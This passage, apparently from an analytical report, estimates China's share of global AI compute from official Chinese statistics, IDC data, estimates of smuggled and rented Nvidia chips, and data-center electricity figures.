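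Some imported chips are not running. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in late 2026, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile equals almost 2% of the world's compute in mid-2026. A series that combines Hong Kong with China, as the Federal Reserve's does, would add the chips to China's total when they arrive in Hong Kong, before any mainland data center has received them.

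## China's own counts of its computing power

Customs records miss the AI chips that China both makes and uses, but the Chinese government publishes its own totals, which should include them. The latest, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 2,185 EFLOPS (exaFLOP/s) at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). If the ministry rates chips at 16-bit precision, as it probably does, that equals about 2.2 million H100s.

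Dividing the ministry's figure for the end of 2025 by the world total from chip sales gives China only about 8% of the world's AI compute, although totals of this size can make China look almost level with the United States.

### Two kinds of computing power

Chinese bodies use "computing power" for a broad total. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from the industry ministry's research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), divides this total into general computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. General computing runs on ordinary servers and intelligent computing runs on AI chips, so only the intelligent part is comparable with other estimates of AI compute.

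CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) put China's broad total at 135 exaFLOP/s. CAICT estimated the general part from servers alone, without personal computers or phones, and left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

IDC's *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), a report on AI computing power in China, explains how IDC estimates intelligent computing. IDC combines its half-yearly tracker of the Chinese market for accelerated servers, which contain AI chips, with the 16-bit speeds of those chips. For general computing, it uses a separate server tracker and the 64-bit speeds of ordinary processors. The results for 2024 are 725.3 EFLOPS of intelligent computing and 71.5 EFLOPS of general computing.

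Adding those two numbers would make little sense because they use different precisions. The American supercomputer Summit, for example, would add 17 times as much to the first total as to the second.

IDC's method can count a server in a hospital as easily as one in a giant cluster. It should also pick up some of the smaller Chinese chip designers that Epoch AI's ownership data leave out. Like any count based on sales, though, it can include servers that nobody has switched on. IDC publishes the series jointly with the Chinese company Inspur (赵, 2026, *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*). Inspur sells AI servers and benefits if the market looks large, but that alone doesn't show that the numbers are wrong.

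### The figures since 2020

IDC's series starts at 75.0 EFLOPS in 2020 and grows almost tenfold by 2024. When IDC published the 2024 figure, it forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025. In the next edition, *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026), IDC forecasts 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, 87.9% more than in 2025. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, about a third above IDC's earlier forecast.

The ministry's figures come from speeches and plans. In an August 2025 speech, vice minister Xiong Jijun gave a figure of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). The ministry's five-year plan for the communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), lists 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 and a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. China's National Data Administration gives 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, for the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing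 power* (2026). Another vice minister gave 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

The last column below shows each total divided by the H100's 16-bit speed. For June 2025, that is (788 × 10^18) / (989 × 10^12), or about 800,000 H100s.

| Date | Maker of the figure | EFLOPS | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
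|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | IDC | 75.0 | 76,000 |
| 2021 | IDC | 155.2 | 157,000 |
| 2022 | IDC | 259.9 | 263,000 |
| 2023 | IDC | 416.7 | 421,000 |
| 2024 | IDC | 725.3 | 733,000 |
| June 2025 | Ministry | 788 | 797,000 |
| End of 2025 | IDC, earlier forecast | 1,037.3 | 1.05 million |
| End of 2025 | IDC, implied by later report | about 1,371 | 1.39 million |
| End of 2025 | Ministry | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
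| March 2026 | Ministry | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | Ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| End of 2026 | IDC, forecast | 2,576.5 | 2.61 million |
| 2030 | Ministry, target | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

IDC has repeatedly forecast too little growth. In the edition before the 2025 report, IDC (2025) expected 1,117.4 EFLOPS in 2027, but China passed that level in 2025 by IDC's later count.

The 2030 target may also prove low. It requires growth of about 44% a year from the end of 2025, and the ministry's total grew by 37% in the first half of 2026 alone. IDC's forecast for 2030 is slightly higher than the target, at 10,524.3 EFLOPS. Even so, the target of 9.9 million H100e is only half of what the world had at the end of 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing faster than 44% a year, China could meet the target and its share could still fall.

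The ministry's series is much less smooth than IDC's. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) gives a figure of 748 EFLOPS for early 2025, so the total rose by only about 40 EFLOPS by June. It rose by 802 in the next six months and by 595 in the six months after that.

The increase of 802 EFLOPS equals the computing power of about 810,000 H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2025. Over the same half-year, the number of standard server racks in Chinese data centers grew by only 27%, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. The two growth rates need not match, because new AI racks can hold far more compute than old ones. But some of the jump may come from better counting. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the ministry announced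 in September 2026 that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, which suggests that its earlier totals missed some sites.

If so, the 177% growth that China Daily gives for the year to June 2026 overstates how much hardware China added.

### From EFLOPS to a share of the world

China's official total is not comparable with the count of known clusters in the United States. The ministry is trying to count everything in China, while the cluster count covers only a small part of American capacity. Known American clusters totaled 910 exaFLOP/s in March 2025, so comparing them with China's 788 exaFLOP/s for June 2025 would wrongly give China 46% of the two countries' combined compute. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), an article from the consultancy Sinolytics, presents the 788 exaFLOP/s alongside Epoch AI's 15% share for China. The two figures cover different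 sets of machines, because the 15% is based on only 190 exaFLOP/s of known Chinese clusters.

A better comparison uses the world total from Epoch AI's sales data, which was about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later. If that total grew 2.6 to 3.3 times a year, it would reach 32–36 million by mid-2026.

| Date | Chinese count | World total, H100e | Implied share for China |
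|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | IDC, 733,000 H100e | 6.7 million | 11% |
| End of 2025 | IDC, 1.39 million H100e | 20 million | 7% |
| End of 2025 | Ministry, 1.61 million H100e | 20 million | 8% |
| June 2026 | Ministry, 2.21 million H100e | 32–36 million | 6–7% |

China's own numbers therefore support a share that is well below 15% and falling, even though the country's capacity is growing quickly. The ministry's 1.61 million H100e is higher than the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's ownership data, but slightly below the total of about 1.8 million from Epoch AI's estimates when smuggled chips are included.

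These shares may still be too high, because the Chinese counts use 16-bit speeds and the world total uses 8-bit speeds. In the cluster count, the paper's conversion to 8-bit speeds lowered China's total by 43%. The same reduction would lower the share based on the ministry's count for the end of 2025 from 8% to under 5%. That correction is probably too large, because part of the 43% reduction came from missing information.

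### Comparisons made in China

CAICT's white papers also compare countries, and they reportedly put the United States and China much closer together than Epoch AI does. This may be partly because the white papers are older. *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* came out in November 2022, a month after the export controls began and before most of the chips that run AI today were made. The cluster data also give China a high share for that period, about 40% at the start of 2022. A large Chinese share in an old white paper is therefore consistent with a much smaller one in 2026.

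CAICT also compares total computing power, which includes ordinary servers, and these can change a country's share considerably. Suppose a country has 15% of the world's AI compute and 30% of its general computing, and the two world totals are equal. Its combined share is 22.5%. If the same hardware is measured at a higher precision that halves the AI chips' speed but leaves the ordinary servers' speed unchanged, the combined share rises to 25%. For a country with a larger share of AI chips than of ordinary servers, counting ordinary servers and using the higher precision would each lower its share.

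A government that wants to know whether its hospitals, banks and factories have enough computers has good reason to include ordinary servers, but the result cannot be used as a measure of the country's share of AI compute.

Index scores are even easier to misread. IDC's *2022-2023全球计算力指数评估报告* (2023) rates 15 countries and gives the United States 82 points and China 71 for 2022. The index combines computing capacity with other measures, such as supporting infrastructure, so these scores do not mean that China has almost as much compute as the United States. The American score rose by five points that year, mainly because of spending by large internet companies, while China's rose by one. CAICT found that China's computing power grew faster than the world average in 2022. The two findings can both be right because CAICT measured growth in computing power alone, while IDC's score also reflects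 other measures.

China's National Data Administration ranks the country second in the world in intelligent computing power, according to CCPIT. The administration's head, Liu Liehong, said in August 2025 that China also ranked second in total computing power, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025).

### IDC's totals as a check on the cluster count

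In every year from 2020 to 2024, the clusters listed by Pilz and colleagues accounted for 10% to 20% of IDC's total for China. This fairly narrow range suggests that growth in their Chinese data mostly reflects growth in China's compute rather than a better search for clusters.

Many Chinese AI computing centers are too small for the researchers' cluster list, so the low percentage does not mean that they missed 80–90% of China's large clusters. A center of 100 PFLOPS is equivalent to only about 100 H100s, but the list required the equivalent of up to 2,000. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) explains that centers with a few hundred PFLOPS are enough for fine-tuning and running models, while training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips.

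By March 2025 the list may have covered China better than it covered the world as a whole. It included 190 exaFLOP/s in China, about a quarter of the 748 exaFLOP/s the ministry counted for early 2025. The list's world total was about 1,220 exaFLOP/s, so if it covered 10–20% of the world's computing power, the true total was between 6,100 and 12,200 exaFLOP/s. The ministry's count is 6–12% of that, which suggests that the 15% share the list gave China was too high.

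This calculation assumes that the Chinese totals are accurate. If they include a lot of capacity that does not exist, the list covered an even larger fraction of China's real compute, and China's true share was even lower.

### Precision, double counting and planned capacity

Neither the ministry's plan nor the news reports of Xiong's speech give the numerical precision behind the totals. Tao labels the 788 EFLOPS as 16-bit, and a comparison with IDC supports this. The ministry's 748 EFLOPS for early 2025 is close to IDC's 725 for 2024, which is explicitly 16-bit. If the ministry had used 8-bit speeds, its 748 EFLOPS would represent only about half the hardware IDC counted.

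Some official statistics seem to combine figures measured at different precisions. People's Posts and Telecommunications News described the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of China's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,140 EFLOPS and leave almost 1,400 EFLOPS for ordinary servers and supercomputers. But IDC expected only 85.8 EFLOPS of general computing in 2025, and the 100 machines in China's official supercomputer ranking for 2024 totaled 1.4 EFLOPS. The 35% probably comes from a separate calculation that rated all the hardware at a single, higher precision, such as 32 bits.

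Provincial figures have the same problem. Intelligent computing made up 65.51 of Jiangsu province's 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or 74%, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Jiangsu may have an unusual number of AI chips, but a different choice of numerical precision could explain the gap just as well.

State bodies can also disagree about the same date. The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June 2026, 50.9% more than at the end of 2025, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That growth rate implies 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which matches the ministry's figure. For June 2026, however, the two bodies' figures differ by 215 EFLOPS, equal to about 217,000 H100s.

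Some platforms pool capacity that other companies own, so a national total could count it twice if both the platform and the owner report it. For example, one scheduling platform offers more than 18,000 PFLOPS from 15 providers, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. There is no direct evidence that double counting has happened.

The evidence that official totals include planned capacity is also indirect. Chinese companies publicize projects before they are running. For example, China Mobile says its AI data centers have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 gigawatts, according to China Daily. The report of Xiong's speech describes the data centers' server racks as "in use", but it is unclear whether that phrase also applies to the 788 EFLOPS.

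IDC's server count gives a rough idea of how large these errors could be, because it should leave out servers that nobody has bought and count a server only once if it changes operators. Its implied total for 2025 is 14% below the ministry's. If IDC's figure is right, double counting and planned capacity together added at most about 220 EFLOPS to the official total, unless the ministry also missed real capacity, which would hide a larger error. IDC's figure could also be too low, for example if its tracker misses smuggled servers.

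### Idle capacity

The evidence for idle capacity is stronger. IDC reports that some AI computing centers have been used less than their builders expected. CAICT finds that use varies widely and singles out centers built by local governments or state-owned companies. Companies that stop training their own models can also end up with spare chips, while those still training large models remain short of them.

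The ministry puts the overall utilization of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%, according to Xinhua. Because this is an average across all computing facilities, the rate for AI chips could be different, and some centers could be nearly empty. Only 110,000 PFLOPS, or 7% of the official total for 2025, could be scheduled through the national computing platform that CCPIT describes. The rest may still have been in use, since most owners presumably run their chips without the platform.

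The Chinese and American capacity figures both include idle chips, so idle chips do not make China's count wrong. Multiplying China's total by 71.4% while leaving the American total unchanged would understate China's share. Estimating shares of compute in use would require a comparable utilization rate for AI chips in every country.

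## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but many get access to them through smuggling or by renting them in data centers abroad. Not counting smuggled or rented chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips raises their share to about 9%, and adding rented chips brings the share they could use to roughly 12–14%.

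Nobody has directly counted smuggled chips or computing rented abroad. The most detailed estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers only hardware that physically entered China.

The estimate combines two calculations, one starting from chips that left legal sales channels outside China and the other from sellers inside China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly match.

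### Chips that left legal channels

The first calculation uses a list of cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equal to about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips (111,000 H100e) in its data centers than it had imported.

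This total could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers there. The total could also be far too low, because investigators and journalists miss many cases. The calculation corrects for both problems:

*chips smuggled* = *chips alleged* × *fraction that reached China* / *fraction detected*

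If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with everything in the smaller cases, the total is about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI typically subtracts 20% for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 150,000, and assumes that 25% of smuggling is discovered. Dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. The full simulation, which draws each input at random from a range, has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

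The fraction detected matters more than any other assumption, and the table varies only this fraction. The shares are based on the 1.11 million H100e that Chinese companies own according to the sales data and a world total of 20 million.

| Fraction detected | Chips smuggled, H100e | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 13.2% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 8.6% |
| 60% | 250,000 | 6.8% |
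| 80% | 190,000 | 6.5% |

There is little direct evidence for the 25% detection rate. Detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced Epoch AI's choice. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The report gives the 90% range for detection as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote, but this inconsistency hardly affects China's share. Whether the rate is 25% or 10% matters much more. Feldgoise makes the same point in his interview with Tavenner, saying it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. For the same number of known chips, 90% hidden implies five times as much smuggling as 50% hidden.

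The result also depends heavily on the Megaspeed case. Excluding it lowers the total in the example above from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the company's chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

Other new evidence points the other way. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. That figure is about 50% more than the total for all the listed cases, though some chips may be counted in both.

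### Chips on sale in China

The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers of banned chips and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. It generally assumes each sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but allows for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to turn to smugglers.

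The midpoints of the 2024 ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or about 118,000 chips in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so sellers are assumed to handle about 82% of the trade. Dividing by 82% raises the 2024 total to about 144,000 chips.

For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because the number of sellers and the volume per seller are both uncertain, and errors in the two multiply.

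Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range, raising its lower end to 290,000, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 in the separate estimates. The narrower range would make sense if the two calculations had unrelated errors, but they rely partly on the same journalism and could be wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

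### How two earlier estimates compare

The sales method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist warn that sellers' figures are probably unreliable.

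Aqib Zakaria extends the estimate to 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Zakaria adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of about 452,000 H100e and a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

The table gives the medians as Epoch AI compares them. The earlier estimates are CNAS's for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 and the total. (The rows do not add up exactly, partly because ChinaTalk counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100.)

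| Period | Earlier estimates, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimates, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes that a larger share were H100s.

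The three estimates are not independent, because the two later ones are partly based on the first. A single news story can also change them substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, because of the indictment in the Supermicro case.

Researchers can trace only a small part of this trade to individual shipments. C4ADS identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is about 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case.

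### What smuggling does to China's share

Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100e as a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home, and 660,000 H100e as roughly 3% of the world's stock. Those comparisons imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic chips and that the world had about 22 million. The ownership data give 1.11 million and 20 million, which are more precise because the 3% is rounded. China's share is similar with either pair of totals.

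| Smuggled chips, H100e | China's share, world total of 20 million | China's share, world total of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 290,000 (low) | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| 660,000 (median) | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 13.6% | 12.7% |

The world total stays the same in each column because it already includes the smuggled chips. Nvidia sold them to other buyers, perhaps including a cloud company in Singapore, and the ownership data list them under "Other". Assigning them to China raises China's share and lowers the share of the supposed buyers. Adding them to the world total as well would count them twice, though with the median estimate this would lower China's share only from 8.9% to 8.6%.

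The size of the "Other" category is another reason to doubt the highest estimates. It contains only about 3 million H100e, and government-backed projects outside the United States and China probably bought more than 1 million of those. If smugglers took another 1.6 million, at most 400,000 would be left for all the smaller cloud companies and other buyers. That seems too few, unless many of the smuggled chips came from the government-backed projects or from companies listed separately in the data. China's share was therefore probably well below 13% at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips.

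If Epoch AI's medians for smuggled chips are right, smuggling also roughly halved the fall in China's share of global AI compute during 2025. Legal and domestic chips alone gave China about 8% of the world total at the end of 2024 and 5.5% a year later. Including smuggled chips raises those shares to about 10% and 9%.

### Checking the estimates against trade records

Trade records provide a check that does not depend on catching smugglers. For 2024 and 2025, Juniewicz found $3.8 billion of server trade between Malaysia and China in Chinese records but only $0.6 billion in Malaysian ones. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because some of it could come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries record trade.

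In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of hardware equaled 141,000 H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e, a bit more than a quarter of the 660,000. If importers declared what the servers sold for in China, where prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, the gap would equal only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e. Chips from this one route would therefore add 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points to China's share.

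Malaysia's records may also miss part of the trade. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia can therefore appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China.

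That ratio includes ordinary servers, so it doesn't measure smuggling. The value of each server is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers recorded from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about what the chips in an AI server cost.

They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the price in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined. The conversion is rough because the mix of chips has changed and some servers may not contain AI chips.

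### Evidence from November and December 2026

The largest recent estimate, also from SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). This excludes the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis sells access to the model behind the figure and has not published the full calculation, so outsiders cannot check it.

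We have to convert 1.5 gigawatts into chips to compare it with the other estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million GPUs, or one kilowatt each. A Blackwell chip alone uses about that much, which leaves almost nothing for cooling and the rest of the server.

The Supermicro case suggests a lower number. Grunewald calculates that the $2.5 billion of servers would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that they contained about 80,000 chips. Each chip therefore needs at least 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run at most about 1.2 million chips. With the same mix of models, those chips would equal about 2.1 million H100e.

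The estimate of 2.1 million H100e is more than three times Epoch AI's median, but it covers almost another year, and the two estimates are much closer as shares of world compute. If the world's stock grew 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, it had reached 46 to 57 million H100e by mid-November 2026, and 2.1 million was about 4% of that. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was 3%.

Testimony to Congress has confirmed that smuggling happens, but not its scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were sending computers with Nvidia chips to China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

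House members had questioned Huang for 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. His testimony therefore gives no reason to choose 290,000 over 1.6 million.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

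A Chinese company can use chips outside China by renting them. Those chips count toward neither China's location share nor its ownership share, even if the company is their only user.

Two of these rentals, both by Chinese companies, together equal about 128,000 H100e, or 11% of what all Chinese companies own in the sales data. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance was deploying 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

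The distinction between owning and renting is not always clear. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, but Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald notes that this makes Alibaba look almost like the owner of the chips.

The amount of computing that Chinese customers rent abroad is even harder to estimate than smuggling because cloud companies do not publish it. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, she starts with the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 and subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that do not rent them out, which leaves 16 million. She then subtracts the compute that American frontier AI developers use, which leaves about 11 million, and lowers this to 9 million after examining the smaller buyers more closely.

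That is all the compute available for rent, so it would be China's total only if no other customer rented any. The lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from reported rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably near this lower limit, if the reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk's estimate is somewhat higher, with a median of about 1.03 million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria assigns a range to each known project, the largest being a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and adds ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. He then multiplies the total to account for unreported rentals. The multiplier, like the detection rate for smuggling, is largely a guess.

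| Chips counted toward China, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.11 million | 5.5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.77 million | 9% |
| Plus rented chips, lower estimate | 2.44 million | 12% |
| Plus rented chips, higher estimate | 2.80 million | 14% |

ChinaTalk also estimates about 2.8 million H100e, but it counts fewer smuggled chips and adds about 200,000 H100e from nine Chinese designers besides Huawei. A companion article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* series works backward from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also gets about 2.8 million. The two writers say they compared results only after finishing. The match may be partly luck, because the second article describes its method as less precise and reliant on guesswork.

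Adding rented chips to smuggled ones can also count some chips twice. If an analyst treats all of Megaspeed's chips as rented to Chinese companies and also counts the 50,000 missing ones as smuggled, China's total is up to 111,000 H100e too high, which would overstate its share by about half a percentage point.

### Comparing countries by the compute they use

The 12–14% is the share of compute that Chinese companies can use, so it is not comparable with the 80–90% that American companies own. If American companies own all the chips that Chinese companies rent, subtracting those 1.03 million H100e from the American total would lower the American share by about 5 percentage points. But Epoch AI notes that all the American hyperscalers except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their compute, and they have customers in many countries. A fair comparison would assign all the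 rented chips to their users, but nobody has the data to do that.

There is little reason to count compute as Chinese only because it runs a Chinese model. At least 16 companies based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). DeepSeek does not control the chips these companies use, and their customers may be anywhere in the world.

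The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using chips rented abroad for large training runs. This seems wrong for a cluster in one place, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other rather than with computers in China.

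A country can also lose access to rented chips much faster than to chips it owns. Renting abroad was generally legal until November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict remote access, largely in response to the Megaspeed case. The rule requires licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, chairman Tim Scott named Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

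Nanos and colleagues report that some data-center operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Many rental contracts run for five to seven years, but Patel and colleagues point out that the United States could cut off access to chips abroad almost instantly, which it cannot do for chips already in China.

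## Shares measured by data-center power and by number of sites

Some estimates compare countries by how much electricity their data centers use, or by how many data centers they have, instead of by chips. Smuggled chips can be missing from official records, but they still need a building and electricity. The United States accounted for about 45% of the world's data-center electricity use in 2024, and China for about 25%. The American lead is much smaller here than in recent chip-based estimates, mainly because the electricity figures cover all data centers, including those for ordinary services such as email and video streaming.

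### Shares of electricity use

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects American data centers to use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%, which implies they used about 240 / 1.3 = 185 TWh in 2024. The same calculation gives about 103 TWh for China, 65 for Europe and 19 for Japan.

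World data-center electricity use rose to 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Data centers use 5% of American electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on IEA data. That is roughly 215 TWh, or 44% of the 2025 world total.

Two other organizations give similar shares for the United States. The Energy Institute puts American data centers at 313 TWh in 2025, nearly 40% of its world total, according to McCarthy's *Data centers use more power in the US*. The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank, puts the world's data centers at about 600 TWh, or nearly 2% of all electricity, with 256 TWh in the United States and 74.4 TWh in China, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

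| Estimate | Year | World, TWh | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2024 | 415 | 45% | 25% |
| IEA data, via Our World in Data | 2025 | 485 | about 44% | – |
| Energy Institute | 2025 | 788 | 40% | – |
| IDCA | 2025 | about 600 | about 43% | about 12% |

The Energy Institute's world total is over 60% higher than the IEA's. Our World in Data attributes part of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the Energy Institute includes and which probably uses 150–200 TWh a year. The methods also differ. S&P Global, which produced the Energy Institute's figures, starts from installed capacity and assumes a utilization rate, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly.

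The estimates for China differ much more than those for the United States. A research institute at State Grid, China's main grid company, expects the country's data centers to use 400 TWh in 2030, double their 2020 level, according to an IEA passage quoted in *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). That implies 200 TWh in 2020, almost twice what the IEA's later projections imply for 2024. If China used 200 TWh in 2024, its share would be 39% and the United States' share would be 36%. The IEA has also changed its US figures. In the same passage, it estimates that US data centers used around 200 TWh in 2022, more than the 185 TWh that its later work implies for 2024.

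A country's share of the world's data-center capacity is easy to confuse with the share of its own electricity that data centers use. In Ireland, for example, data centers use more than 20% of the country's electricity.

### AI data centers alone

AI-focused data centers used 155 of the 485 TWh of electricity that all data centers consumed in 2025, or about a third. Consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by 50% that year, according to the IEA, compared with 17% for all data centers.

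There is no comparable split by country. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) states that the national data do not allow a separate estimate for AI. Its article suggests, however, that AI-focused sites probably use around 2% of American electricity. Taken literally, that would be about 85 TWh, or 55% of the world's AI-focused total. But data centers use 5% of American electricity, and applying AI's worldwide share of data-center power, one-third, gives 1.6%, which also rounds to 2%. If the figure was calculated this way, it assumes that AI takes the same fraction of data-center power in the United States as elsewhere, so it cannot show whether the American share of AI power is larger than the American share of all data-center power.

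### Two 100-megawatt sites

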